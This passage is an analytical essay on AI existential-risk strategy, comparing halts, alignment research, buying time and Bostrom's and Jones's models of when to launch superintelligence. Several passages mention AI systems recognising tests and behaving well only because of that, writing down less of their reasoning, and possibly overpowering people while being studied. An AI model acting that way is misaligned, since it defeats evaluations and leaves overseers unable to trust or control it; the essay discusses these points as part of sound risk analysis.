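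Yudkowsky had described the curve five years earlier in a fictional dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. An investor asks a security expert to help a company that is building trading drones and whose boss has no interest in security. The investor hopes some advice might raise the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10%. The expert replies that the odds against it are more like 1,000,000 to 1, and that very tactful advice might cut them to 200,000 to 1. Both round to a 0% chance of success. But if a project started with a 15% chance, hard work might raise that to 30% or even 80%.

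The rule is plausible because a project far from success usually has many problems, and fixing one leaves the others. But it is an assumption, and it may not hold in a neglected field, where the first few researchers may find easy improvements worth several bits each while later ones struggle to add a tenth of a bit.

The curve favours the strategy whose chance is nearer 50%. Suppose a halt has a 20% chance and success without one has a 2% chance, with A still at 50%. Doubling the odds of a halt raises h to 33% and adds 6.4 points to P, while doubling the odds of success without a halt raises a to 3.9% and adds only 1.5. Working on the halt now adds about four times as much, although the original example favoured alignment research point for point. If both chances start at 5%, the curve affects both equally and the ratio stays at 2.1 in favour of alignment research.

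Log-odds therefore work well for tracking progress on a single goal, but not for comparing two. One bit on h does a different amount of good from one bit on a, so choosing between them requires converting both into changes in P.

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepts the aim of maximising the log-odds of survival, at least for the sake of argument, but finds Yudkowsky's framing depressing and doubts it would help him pursue that aim. His alternative, playing to your outs, comes from card games, where a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the game. The two attitudes recommend much the same work, and people probably differ in which one keeps them working.

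### When nobody knows how hard alignment is

The S-curve gives pessimists a reason to abandon alignment research only if they know where on the curve the problem sits. Suppose someone's best guess is that alignment is extremely hard, with a 0.1% chance of success. If they were certain of that, a small push would help about 1/250 as much as it would at 50%. But if they also see a 10% probability that the problem is only moderately hard, with a 50% chance of success, their average estimate rises to about 5%, and the expected benefit of a push is 26 times what their best guess alone implied. Nearly all of that benefit comes from the possibility that the problem is only moderately hard.

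Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), a research organisation's essay on whether humanity will achieve a great future, supplies the general formula. If p is the true chance of success, and p̄ is the average of the values that somebody thinks p might have, then the expected effect of a small push is proportional to

p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(p)

where Var(p) is the variance, a measure of how widely the possible values are spread. The minus sign shows that uncertainty also has a cost. A person who was certain that the chance was 5% would expect nearly twice as much from a push as the person above, whose 5% mixes an almost hopeless case with an even one. In the most extreme case, 5% means a 5% probability that success is guaranteed and a 95% probability that it is impossible, and then no push makes any difference.

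The essay gives the example of a city council vote. A campaigner may give a bill even odds because the councillors are undecided, or because they will all follow a mayor who has already made a decision the campaigner doesn't know. Lobbying the councillors helps much more if they are undecided. On the essay's rough numbers, this kind of uncertainty cuts the expected effect of work on a great future by about 60%. That is a modest correction compared with the uncertainty in many other quantities in the argument, which is a factor of ten or more. The formula also assumes that a unit of effort shifts the log-odds by the same amount whether the problem is easy or hard, but Forethought warns that the shift varies enormously between real problems.

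*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* similarly warns that the less sure people are how much effort a problem needs, the less likely their own contribution is to decide whether it gets solved. This is a useful correction for someone who estimates that success is just within reach. But for a pessimist, who estimates that it is far out of reach, uncertainty mostly adds cases in which effort matters.

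*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, which first appeared with the Global Priorities Project, offers a different model that gives rough numbers. In it, a problem is solved once total effort passes a hidden threshold. If people don't know the threshold even to within a factor of ten, the post suggests treating every doubling of effort within the plausible range as equally likely to be the one that succeeds. Suppose that alignment might take anywhere from 1,000 to 1,000,000 researcher-years. That range contains about ten doublings, so each adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success. Someone who thinks it 80% likely that no amount of effort would be enough can multiply by the remaining 20%, which leaves about 2 points per doubling. That is small, but more than the zero suggested by the despairing version of the S-curve. Each additional researcher-year adds less as the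 total grows, and adds a tenth as much after 10,000 researcher-years as after 1,000.

Pessimists such as Yudkowsky would reject the even spread because they think they have specific evidence, including the argument about the first critical attempt, for putting almost all the probability at the hard end. The strength of this objection depends on how much confidence such arguments deserve in a field with no past cases. Even 90% confidence leaves the 10% that accounted for most of the result in the example above. The same reasoning applies to the politics, since people who are sure that no government would ever agree to a halt may also be wrong.

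### Four ways to survive

Humanity might also survive in ways other than a halt or alignment. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from a two-step argument that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. The paper then lists four ways one of the steps could fail. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming that powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. If AI does become extremely powerful, people may still survive through alignment, because the AI's goals give it no reason to destroy them. They may also survive through oversight, because they can reliably detect and disable any AI that aims to destroy them.

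The paper treats these as four layers of protection, any one of which is enough. To find the chance of destruction, one multiplies together the chances that each layer fails, assuming that the earlier layers have already failed. That condition matters because a world too divided to agree on a ban may also be too careless to align its AI. Several imaginary characters supply the numbers:

| Character | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
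|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

The believer in alignment, for instance, gets a risk of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%. Differences about each layer multiply, so the pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The paper also describes a hesitant pessimist who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of success. It puts this pessimist's risk between 24% and 81%, though the lower figure should be 32%.

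Cappelen and colleagues use the model mainly to argue against complacency. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% must still think there is at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works if neither plateau happens, to keep the risk of destruction from exceeding 5%. They think the obstacles to each story are too serious for that much confidence. AI has continued to improve very quickly since they wrote, which makes a technical plateau soon look less likely.

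The model also shows where raising a layer's chance of success by one percentage point would reduce the risk most, which the paper doesn't calculate. For the believer in alignment, an extra point on alignment cuts the risk by 0.43 points, and an extra point on the ban cuts it by 0.27. For the believer in a ban, the figures are 0.60 for alignment and 0.68 for the ban. In both cases the extra point helps more on the layer that is already more likely to work, because taking one point off a 50% chance of failure removes a fiftieth of the whole risk, while taking one point off an 80% chance removes an eightieth.

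This is the opposite of the familiar advice to strengthen the weakest link, which applies when every link has to hold. That advice would apply to a plan to halt first and solve alignment during the halt, because both steps have to work. So it matters whether a campaigner sees the halt as a way to survive in itself or as preparation for friendly AI.

In the survival-story model a ban is enough by itself, which is equivalent to setting A at 100% in the simpler model. If h and a are both 5%, adding a point to either is then worth the same 0.95 points. But the definition of success is much stricter, because the ban has to hold for a few thousand years, so a two-year pause would not qualify. A short pause has a higher h and a lower A than a permanent ban. Someone who combines the higher h with the higher A is assuming a halt as easy to get as a short pause and as protective as a permanent ban.

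Survival is also a lower standard than a good outcome. The paper counts a future as survival even if AI rules politically, as long as people still make meaningful choices about their own lives. Sparrow, who objects even to a kind master, would not call such a future good.

### Buying time

Some work fits neither strategy neatly, because it delays superintelligence without stopping it. In 2022 Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued that more alignment researchers should switch to such work. Their main reason was that somebody who delays dangerous AI by a year gives every researcher another year, while a researcher who spends that year on alignment adds only one year of work. They thought about half of the field should be buying time, and believed about 20% was. They had modest projects in mind: safety tests that might persuade a company to hold back a dangerous model, experiments that demonstrate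 theoretical problems in real systems, and conversations with the people who build AI.

They gave two more reasons to buy time. The best researchers may each be worth more than 50 to 100 median ones, so a median researcher who buys time gives it to people who can use it better. And a year gained just before superintelligence arrives may be worth more than a year gained now. The field will be larger by then, researchers will know what kind of system they have to align, and AI assistants could make a year's work perhaps 5 to 10 times as valuable. They roughly estimated that an hour spent buying time yields 1.5 to 5 hours of research, adjusted for quality, but they were still revising the estimate.

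An obvious objection to buying time is that AI developers far outnumber safety researchers. People in the debate at the time estimated that there were about 300 safety researchers and perhaps 30,000 people advancing AI, so trying to slow the developers looks like a hopeless use of a researcher's time. Defenders of buying time replied that a small delay would be enough. One researcher in 300 does about 1/300 of the field's work, so a year spent on buying time matches a year of research if it delays superintelligence by 1/300 of a year, or about 1.2 days.

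Both sides are describing the same quantity, because delaying 30,000 developers by 1.2 days undoes about 100 developer-years of work, which is the hundred-to-one ratio. The question is whether one person can do that in a year. Persuading a hundred developers to stop work for a year would be very hard, but helping to write a safety test or rule that delays every developer by two days could be enough, and people do sometimes write rules that affect a whole industry. The break-even delay also shrinks as the alignment field grows, to about three hours for a field of 3,000, although a larger AI industry is harder to delay. Uneven talent shrinks it too. If ten of the 300 alignment researchers were each worth a hundred ordinary ones, an ordinary researcher would need to cause a delay of only about seven hours.

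These estimates leave out possible harm. Larsen and colleagues acknowledged that slowing the more careful companies could let a less careful one build powerful AI first, which Larsen considered the best argument against their proposal. The commenter habryka thought buying time might be the best use of his own effort, but expected the world to get worse if many people took the advice, partly because telling people how powerful AI will be often makes them want to build it. He also feared that a community organised around persuasion would start to exaggerate and lose the habits of clear thinking that alignment work needs. These are risks of careless outreach more than of delay, and they probably apply less to technical work such as safety tests. But even a loss of 1.2 days, the amount a project needed to gain to succeed, would do more harm than the researcher's ordinary work did good.

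Even a full extra year may help less than it seems to. Suppose, as above, that each doubling of effort adds 10 points to the chance of solving alignment. If the field would otherwise have ten years of steady work, an eleventh year adds 10% more effort, which raises that chance by about 1.4 points. If the last year is worth several ordinary ones, the gain is several times larger.

### Are the chances too small to act on?

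Some people distrust all such calculations because they seem to let enormous stakes justify anything. Suppose a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save a trillion trillion lives. Even if the promise has only a one in a trillion chance of being true, the expected number of lives saved is a trillion. Almost everyone thinks it would be foolish to pay. Philosophers use the word "fanaticism" for the view that a big enough prize always outweighs a sure benefit, however small the chance of winning it. Anyone who rejects fanaticism might also refuse to spend a career trying to prevent an AI catastrophe that will probably happen anyway.

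The chances in this debate are mostly not that small. The 7.25% in the original example is about one in fourteen, and doctors and engineers act on smaller chances every day. One person's effect is much smaller. If 300 researchers together raised a by five percentage points, each would contribute one chance in 6,000 on average. But people fasten their seat belts on journeys where a serious crash is far less likely than that. They also vote and contribute to vaccination campaigns, where each person's share of a worthwhile joint effort is tiny.

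The stakes do not have to be astronomical either. About eight billion people are alive now, so a one-in-a-million chance of saving them all is worth 8,000 lives on average, without counting future generations. The objection has more force against the impersonal view, which also counts everyone who would exist if humanity survived. If that means trillions of future people, a one-in-a-trillion chance can start to dominate the calculation, and in that case the comparison with the stranger is fair.

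This comparison is also fair to somebody who really believes that the odds are a million to one against. For that person, a project that quintuples the chance of survival adds only four chances in a million, and a side effect that reduced the chance of survival by slightly more than that would outweigh it. Estimates in this field are nowhere near precise enough to rule out such a side effect, so at these odds nobody can tell whether the project helps or harms. That seems a better reason for caution than the charge of irrationality.

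Yudkowsky, who thinks the odds are very poor, warned in his 2022 proposal against a related mistake. People meet an obstacle that would doom their plan, reason that everyone will die anyway if the obstacle is real, and go on as if it weren't. They usually do this more than once. Three such assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, give a plan a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, and its supporters may still feel that they are making a reasonable bet. Both sides can make this mistake. A campaigner can assume that China will agree, that secret projects will be easy to find and that the public will stay interested for decades. An alignment researcher can assume that progress will be gradual, that tests will reveal bad goals and that the leading company will stop when asked. Any estimate of h or a has to include the chance that each of these assumptions is false.

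## How long is it worth waiting for a safer AI?

Even if every developer halted on the same day, nobody cheated, and development could resume at any time, people would still have to decide when to resume it. Each year of waiting gives researchers time to reduce misalignment risk, but in the meantime people go on dying of cancer and old age, and a war or an engineered plague might destroy civilisation first. How long to wait depends mostly on how fast the risk falls and on whether the interests of people who do not exist yet count.

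### If future generations count

Bostrom argued for patience in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The universe has room for enormous numbers of people, so any delay in developing the technology to settle it loses a great many possible lives. But because stars last for billions of years, a delay of ten million years would lose less than 1% of what is available, whereas extinction would lose all of it. He concluded that, on the impersonal view, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

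In a more realistic comparison, one supporter of a pause assumes that superintelligence has a 50% chance of going well if it arrives in 2034 and a 70% chance if people delay it until 2100. This person values a good outcome in 2034 at 10²⁶ dollars and puts the cost of the 66-year delay at 10²⁴ dollars, mainly because people die or suffer while they wait. Waiting then has an expected value of about 6.9 × 10²⁵ dollars, compared with 5 × 10²⁵ for going ahead. Because the delay costs only 1% of the value of a good outcome, it would break even if it raised the chance of success from 50% to just 51%.

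A commenter objected that this leaves out the chance that something else destroys civilisation before 2100. The objection is fair, but waiting is still better unless that chance is above about 28%, or roughly 0.5% a year, because waiting adds 20 points to the chance of success. Someone who thinks decades of further work would also fail would put the chance of success at 50% in both years, and would gain nothing by waiting.

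### When to stop waiting

A simple model shows how these quantities trade off. Let p be the misalignment risk if people launch superintelligence now, and suppose that research reduces p by a fraction r each year. Let b be the background risk, the yearly chance of a disaster from some other cause. If p starts at p₀ and people launch after t years, the chance of a good outcome is

P(t) = e^(−bt) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))

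The first factor is the chance of lasting until the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. One more year of waiting lowers the misalignment risk by rp. It also costs b(1 − p), because a disaster during the wait only matters in the cases where the launch would have succeeded. Waiting pays as long as rp is the larger of the two. They are equal when

p = b/(b + r)

and that is the time to launch. Suppose the misalignment risk starts at 90% and falls by 5% of its current level each year:

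| Background risk per year | Launch when misalignment risk reaches | Wait | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 77 years | 91% |
| 0.5% | 9% | 46 years | 72% |
| 1% | 17% | 34 years | 59% |
| 2.5% | 33% | 20 years | 41% |

Launching at once would give a 10% chance of a good outcome in every row. Most of the benefit of waiting comes early. With a background risk of 0.1%, the first 20 years raise the chance from 10% to 66%, and the next 57 add only 25 points more. A halt that ended decades too soon could therefore still provide most of the benefit of an ideal one.

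All this assumes that r stays constant, but alignment research might slow down or stall during a halt. Slower progress makes the best wait longer, but only up to a point. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the best wait is 26 years if the misalignment risk falls by 20% a year, 229 years if it falls by 1%, and nearly 600 years if it falls by 0.1%. If it falls by only 0.01% a year, the best wait is zero, because civilisation would probably end before the research made much difference.

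Launching at once with a 90% chance of catastrophe comes out best because the model gives no value to a future without superintelligence. Background risk will end that future sooner or later, so the model counts it as a failure even if it lasts for centuries. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, civilisation would last another thousand years on average, and most people would think those years worth having. Without safety progress, there is no reason to launch later rather than now, and the choice between now and never depends on how good life is without superintelligence. If a good future with superintelligence is worth twice as much as those thousand years, people should launch only if the misalignment risk is below 50%. If it is worth a million times as much, they should launch even at 99.99%.

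### Bostrom's case for people alive today

The last row of the table roughly fits the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, the relevant risk of waiting is that these people die ordinary deaths, which is far more likely in any given year than the end of civilisation. A person who can expect another 40 years has, on average, about a 2.5% chance of dying each year.

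Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what follows from this view. He thinks AI development is more like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette, the comparison its opponents often make. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within a few decades unless medicine improves enormously. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say this will happen if nobody builds it.

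His first model offers only two options, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07%, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

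(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on how much life the technology adds. If people gained only 20 years, for an average of 60, it would be 33%. It would go back up to 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good.

Bostrom then considers when people should launch if safety work reduces the risk over time. The result is close to the rule above with b at 2.5%. For a risk of catastrophe that starts at 50%, the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give a best wait of 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, 3.9 years if it falls by 50% and 1.7 years if it falls by 90%. If it falls by only 1% a year, launching at once is best. The 1,400-year figure hardly affects these waits. With risk falling by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 18.6%, and if people could live for a million years instead, that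 threshold would rise only to 19.2%.

Later versions of the model add three complications. The first is discounting, which means caring less about years that are further away. The second is that life after the launch becomes better as well as longer. The third is risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them, so an extra year seems worth less to someone who already expects many.

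| Version of the model | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 80% risk, falling 10% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 14.3 years |
| With 3% yearly discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 75.8 years |
| With discounting, and life after launch twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 27.1 years |
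| The same, with risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting makes by far the largest difference when safety improves slowly. At 3% a year, an average of 1,400 more years of life is worth only about 33 years to someone deciding today, and an average of 40 is worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, rather than 35 times as much, and the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching drops from 97% to 44%. When safety improves by 10% a year, discounting adds only about two years to the wait. It can shorten the wait if life after the launch is much better than life before it, because impatient people want the better life to start soon.

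These waits end while the danger is still large. In the last version of the model, someone facing a 50% risk that everybody dies, falling by 10% a year, would launch when the risk reached about 21%. Under the simple rule with a background risk of 0.1%, they would launch at about 1% for the same rate of progress. A few years' wait is worthwhile here on both moral views, but they differ on whether to keep waiting after that.

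For people who think the risk is lower, the person-affecting view gives little reason to wait. With a 10% misalignment risk, for example, waiting is worthwhile in the basic version only if safety work reduces the risk by more than about 20% a year.

One of Bostrom's simplifications makes waiting look worse than it is. He assumes everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year. The real number is about 62 million, or 0.75% of the population, because most people alive today are fairly young and have decades left to live. Setting b to 0.75% in the earlier example lengthens the wait from 20 years to 39. That is too long, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. The best wait is probably between 20 and 39 years.

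The best launch date also differs from person to person. In the basic version, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, a person with ten years left does best if the launch comes within months, and a person with sixty years left if it comes after nearly 13 years. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor generally have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain. Many moral theories give extra weight to the worst off, and he thinks this favours launching sooner.

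Bostrom rejects the view that a person who has lived about seventy years has had a full life and loses little by dying. That view would favour the young and justify a longer wait. He thinks extra years seem unappealing in old age mainly because of the illness and loneliness that now come with them, which he expects superintelligence to cure.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once AGI exists, followed by diminishing returns. The burst would come because researchers could run the real system under controlled conditions, look for ways it fails and use it to help with the research. Before AGI exists, they have to work with weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over.

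In his example, risk falls by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available, then 25% a year for one year, 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. The first 1.3 years would cut the risk roughly in half. If AGI were available today and the third-stage rate were 5%, the best pause before full deployment would be 1.3 years for a starting risk of 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for a starting risk of 80% or more.

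If the people in charge could also control how soon AGI arrived, they would often do best to hurry towards it and then pause before deploying it, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI is ten years away, the risk today is 50%, and safety work reduces it by 5% a year until AGI arrives. The best plan in Bostrom's table is to skip the ten years, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. This raises the risk at launch from about 16% to about 26%, but people get the benefits ten years earlier. Bostrom adds that the arrival date is probably harder to influence than the pause, because it depends on technical difficulty and competition.

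This is an argument against halting now and for keeping the ability to halt later, but it depends on the assumed schedule. Many of the best pauses in Bostrom's table last 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years because those are the points where he assumed that progress would slow down. He had to guess, since nobody has data on how safety research goes once AGI exists. The plan also needs developers to recognise the right moment and be able to stop then, under what may be the strongest competitive pressure they have ever faced. And it assumes that people can study the finished system safely before they deploy it. Pessimists doubt this, since a system that could overpower everyone might do so during the study.

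The length of the pause can also depend on test results. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, but imperfect tests provide evidence as work goes on. People then launch early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing. In a scenario with AGI five years away, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly increase the risk. Tests help only if developers act on the results, as Bostrom acknowledges, and they would be less useful if a model behaved well because it recognised a test.

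Better medicine would also lengthen the best pause. Suppose AGI were available now with an 80% risk, and death rates fell to those of healthy 20-year-olds before anyone deployed it. The best pause would grow from 6.3 years to 18, or to 34 with a lower discount rate. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise in death rates is more likely than a sudden fall around the time AGI arrives, because weaker AI could help people make biological weapons or provoke a major war, while new drugs take years to test and distribute. One LessWrong commenter thought Bostrom should have estimated the chance of a breakthrough against ageing without superintelligence. That seems right, because such a breakthrough would remove most of the reason to hurry.

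### Objections to Bostrom's argument

The most common complaint is that the paper leaves out almost everything people value about the future. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this especially strange because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to persuade people that future generations matter. He also thinks Bostrom misjudges what living people want, since many of them care about what happens after their deaths, and hardly anyone would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom does discuss concern for others, but only for people already alive. He argues that it roughly cancels out, because old people want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and young people want an earlier one for their grandparents'.

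A LessWrong commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations who cared only about themselves would have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality, and the people now considering that bet would probably not exist. Bostrom had already told another commenter that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated morality, and that examining the parts separately is useful.

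Even a small concern for future generations can justify a much longer wait. One reader rebuilt the basic model and supposed that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, people who care only about their own life expectancy would wait about 9 years and launch at a risk of 32%. People willing to make the sacrifice could wait about 22 years and launch at 16%. A 10% sacrifice can more than double the wait because life expectancy changes slowly around the launch date that maximizes it.

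One reader also objected to the 97% figure. According to a footnote in the paper, the risk can mean the share of humanity that a launch would kill, instead of the chance that it kills everyone. The reader pointed out that, under the first model, it would then be acceptable to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find this monstrous, but a 97% chance of killing everybody is worse for anyone who cares about the future, because the surviving 3% could have descendants.

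Bostrom replied that he was not offering 97% as an acceptable risk. The model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to that level, and it leaves out fairness and risk aversion, which is why he built the later models. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing a technology to develop is not. This answers the charge that he recommends the gamble, but average life expectancy remains a poor guide to large risks in the later models, and some of them still support launching at a risk of one in five or more.

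Häggström also objects that nobody has asked the world's population to consent to superintelligence, whereas a patient consents to surgery. He grants that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he suggests that a solid majority of the world's people should agree first. Bostrom's paper does not mention consent. When a commenter raised a similar point, Bostrom answered that one can work out what a choice would mean for people's interests without settling who should make it.

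Häggström also accuses Bostrom of leaving himself room to deny what readers will take from the paper. Bostrom writes that the paper supports no particular policy, but its most memorable lines favour speed, and Häggström fears that policymakers or the heads of AI companies will use it to justify racing. A LessWrong commenter predicted the same, and Bostrom called that plausible. The paper's tables support more caution than those lines suggest. If the risk is 50% or more and research could reduce it by 10% a year, waiting several years is the best choice in nearly every version of the model, even though the model gives no weight to future generations.

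### Is wealth worth the risk?

Bostrom's models are mainly about length of life. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) asks how much extinction risk people should accept for the sake of economic growth. An earlier working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), gives an example in which running advanced AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly chance of extinction, a figure Jones made up for illustration. He estimates that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption to an average American. This multiple rises as people get richer, because life gets better and one more purchase matters less. Running the AI is worthwhile until the multiple reaches 10, the ratio of growth to risk.

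How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money falls. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, people should run the AI for 40 years, which would raise incomes 55-fold at a total extinction risk of one in three. If the benefit falls somewhat faster, which economists also consider realistic, they should stop after 4.5 years, with incomes up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. On a still more cautious assumption, they should stop after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio is 5, which is already below 6, so people should not run the AI at all.

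But if AI also halved death rates, Jones estimates that even the most cautious of these people would accept a risk of about 25%. Either cancer or AI can kill a person, so a large enough cut in the risk from one can make up for the risk from the other. Jones and Bostrom use different models but agree on this, which suggests that the case for hurrying depends mainly on medicine. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence would greatly extend life has little reason to accept a large risk of extinction, however rich it might make the survivors.

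The AI in Jones's model never gets safer, so the model can't be used to work out how long to wait for improvement. Houlden (2024) extends it to cases in which a pause or spending on safety reduces the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. If the danger falls within the next 20 years, that could justify spending 5% of GDP every year on reducing it, depending on how effectively the spending reduces the risk. In most of the cases he models, at least 1% of GDP is justified even without counting future generations. A person-affecting view can therefore support a great deal of alignment research even if it gives little support to a long wait.

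### How much progress makes another year worthwhile?

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, considers whether one more year of waiting is worthwhile. He thinks ignoring future people would be a glaring moral omission, but he accepts that delay does harm whether or not they are counted. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he estimates the background risk of a civilisation-ending disaster at 0.1% a year, or about 10% over a century. Even if superintelligence removed both dangers, another year of waiting would be worthwhile if it reduced misalignment risk by about 0.1 percentage points, when the aim is the survival of civilisation, or by about 1 percentage point, when the aim is to save the lives of people now alive.

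These figures are slightly too demanding, because a death during the wait counts against waiting only if the launch would have gone well. At a misalignment risk of 50%, half as much progress is enough. Carlsmith thinks research could easily meet the standard for several years, though perhaps not for decades, since the easiest improvements come first. He would expect a halt to last for years in a world that could start and stop one sensibly. He mainly worries that the background risk might be much higher by then, for instance if AI had made biological weapons easier to produce.

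His estimate avoids some of the weaknesses of the larger models because people can decide one year at a time, without predicting how safety will improve over half a century. But they still have to measure progress to within about a percentage point, and current estimates of misalignment risk range from a few percent to near certainty. Researchers who disagree this much about the level of risk will find it hard to agree that it fell by half a point last year. It would probably take a clear breakthrough or a long run of failures to settle the question.

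Carlsmith warns supporters of a halt against demanding a formal proof of safety, or near-total agreement among experts, before ending it. Suppose the misalignment risk started at 90% and fell by 5% a year, and people insisted on waiting until it reached 0.1%. They would wait 136 years instead of 77. With a background risk of 0.1%, this would lower the chance of a good outcome only from 91% to 87%, so on the impersonal view it would be a fairly small mistake. But almost everyone alive when the halt began would have died before it ended.

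## Does alignment research need AI to keep advancing?

Waiting for a safer AI makes sense only if alignment research keeps progressing in the meantime. In September 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, quoting podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reports that Patel objected, asking "Pause to do what?" and writing that a pause right now would increase the risk of an AI takeover.

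Patel expects an intelligence explosion, a period in which AIs do the research that produces better AIs, so that progress keeps speeding up. He would support a pause just before it to make sure that the AIs about to start it were well monitored, robustly aligned and able to align their successors. But he thinks a halt today would be hard to sustain, and that computing infrastructure would build up in the meantime.

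The answer to his question affects what a halt should forbid. If a halt is meant to give researchers time to study AI, they need models to study and the compute to run them. If the time is for something else, such as waiting for wiser researchers, the halt could be much stricter.

### The case that research would stall

In a 2023 online debate about pausing AI, one opponent of a pause argued that alignment research depends on a feedback loop. People rarely get a complex system right the first time, so researchers have to see a model misbehave, choose a correction and test it. A pause would have limited them to models no stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, which the opponent thought they could already align quite well. The opponent's main evidence was the field's history. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on,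 and they mostly produced theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. Much of that work, including MIRI's, led nowhere. The opponent expected a pause to bring those conditions back, with plausible but false ideas becoming orthodoxy because no experiment could refute them.

*Against racing to AGI* reports two reasons for thinking that alignment research depends on progress in frontier AI. First, stronger models are better to study, because it is often hard to tell whether results from weak systems will carry over to powerful ones. Second, stronger models can do some of the research themselves. If both effects are large, slowing AI development also slows alignment research, so the extra time is worth less than it seems.

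The historical evidence is weaker than it looks. If AI development halted in late 2026, researchers would be better equipped than they were in 2019 because they would keep today's models, which can prove famous theorems and run long projects. MIRI's failure is also what one would expect if alignment were very hard. A critic made this point in the 2023 debate, adding that the training that makes chatbots polite may only teach them to play a nicer character. If so, the feedback loop has helped researchers change how chatbots act without helping them solve alignment.

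Researchers also have plenty of alignment work to do on existing models. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that they could still study today's systems if companies stopped building more powerful ones tomorrow. For example, they could work on interpretability, which tries to explain what a model is computing from its internal activity. Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, discusses a recent claim that individual neurons mostly have a single meaning, which would let researchers label them one by one. He thinks the first reactions exaggerated the claim's importance, but it lowered his estimate of how hard the problem is. Labelling an existing model's neurons doesn't require a stronger model. A company that paused could also add people to such work, as the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving recommends in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026).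 He objects to critics who assume that a pausing company would fire its capability researchers instead of moving them to alignment and products.

It is unclear whether stronger models are better to study. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. So alignment methods can improve along with capabilities. But Transformer reports that Astra writes down less of its reasoning and often recognises when it is being tested, and that Apollo Research concluded this made its tests less useful. A stronger model can therefore be harder to learn from even if it more closely resembles the dangerous models that researchers worry about.

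### Time at each level

Even if alignment research depends heavily on stronger models, slower development can still help. Let c be the capability of the best models available, s(c) the safety progress that researchers make per year with models of that level, and v the speed at which capability grows. For each unit by which capability rises, researchers make

s(c)/v

units of safety progress. Halving v doubles that at every level, however steeply s rises with c. *Against racing to AGI* makes the same argument in words: if development is twice as fast, researchers have each generation of models for half as long before a stronger one replaces it, and they reach every later level having done less safety work.

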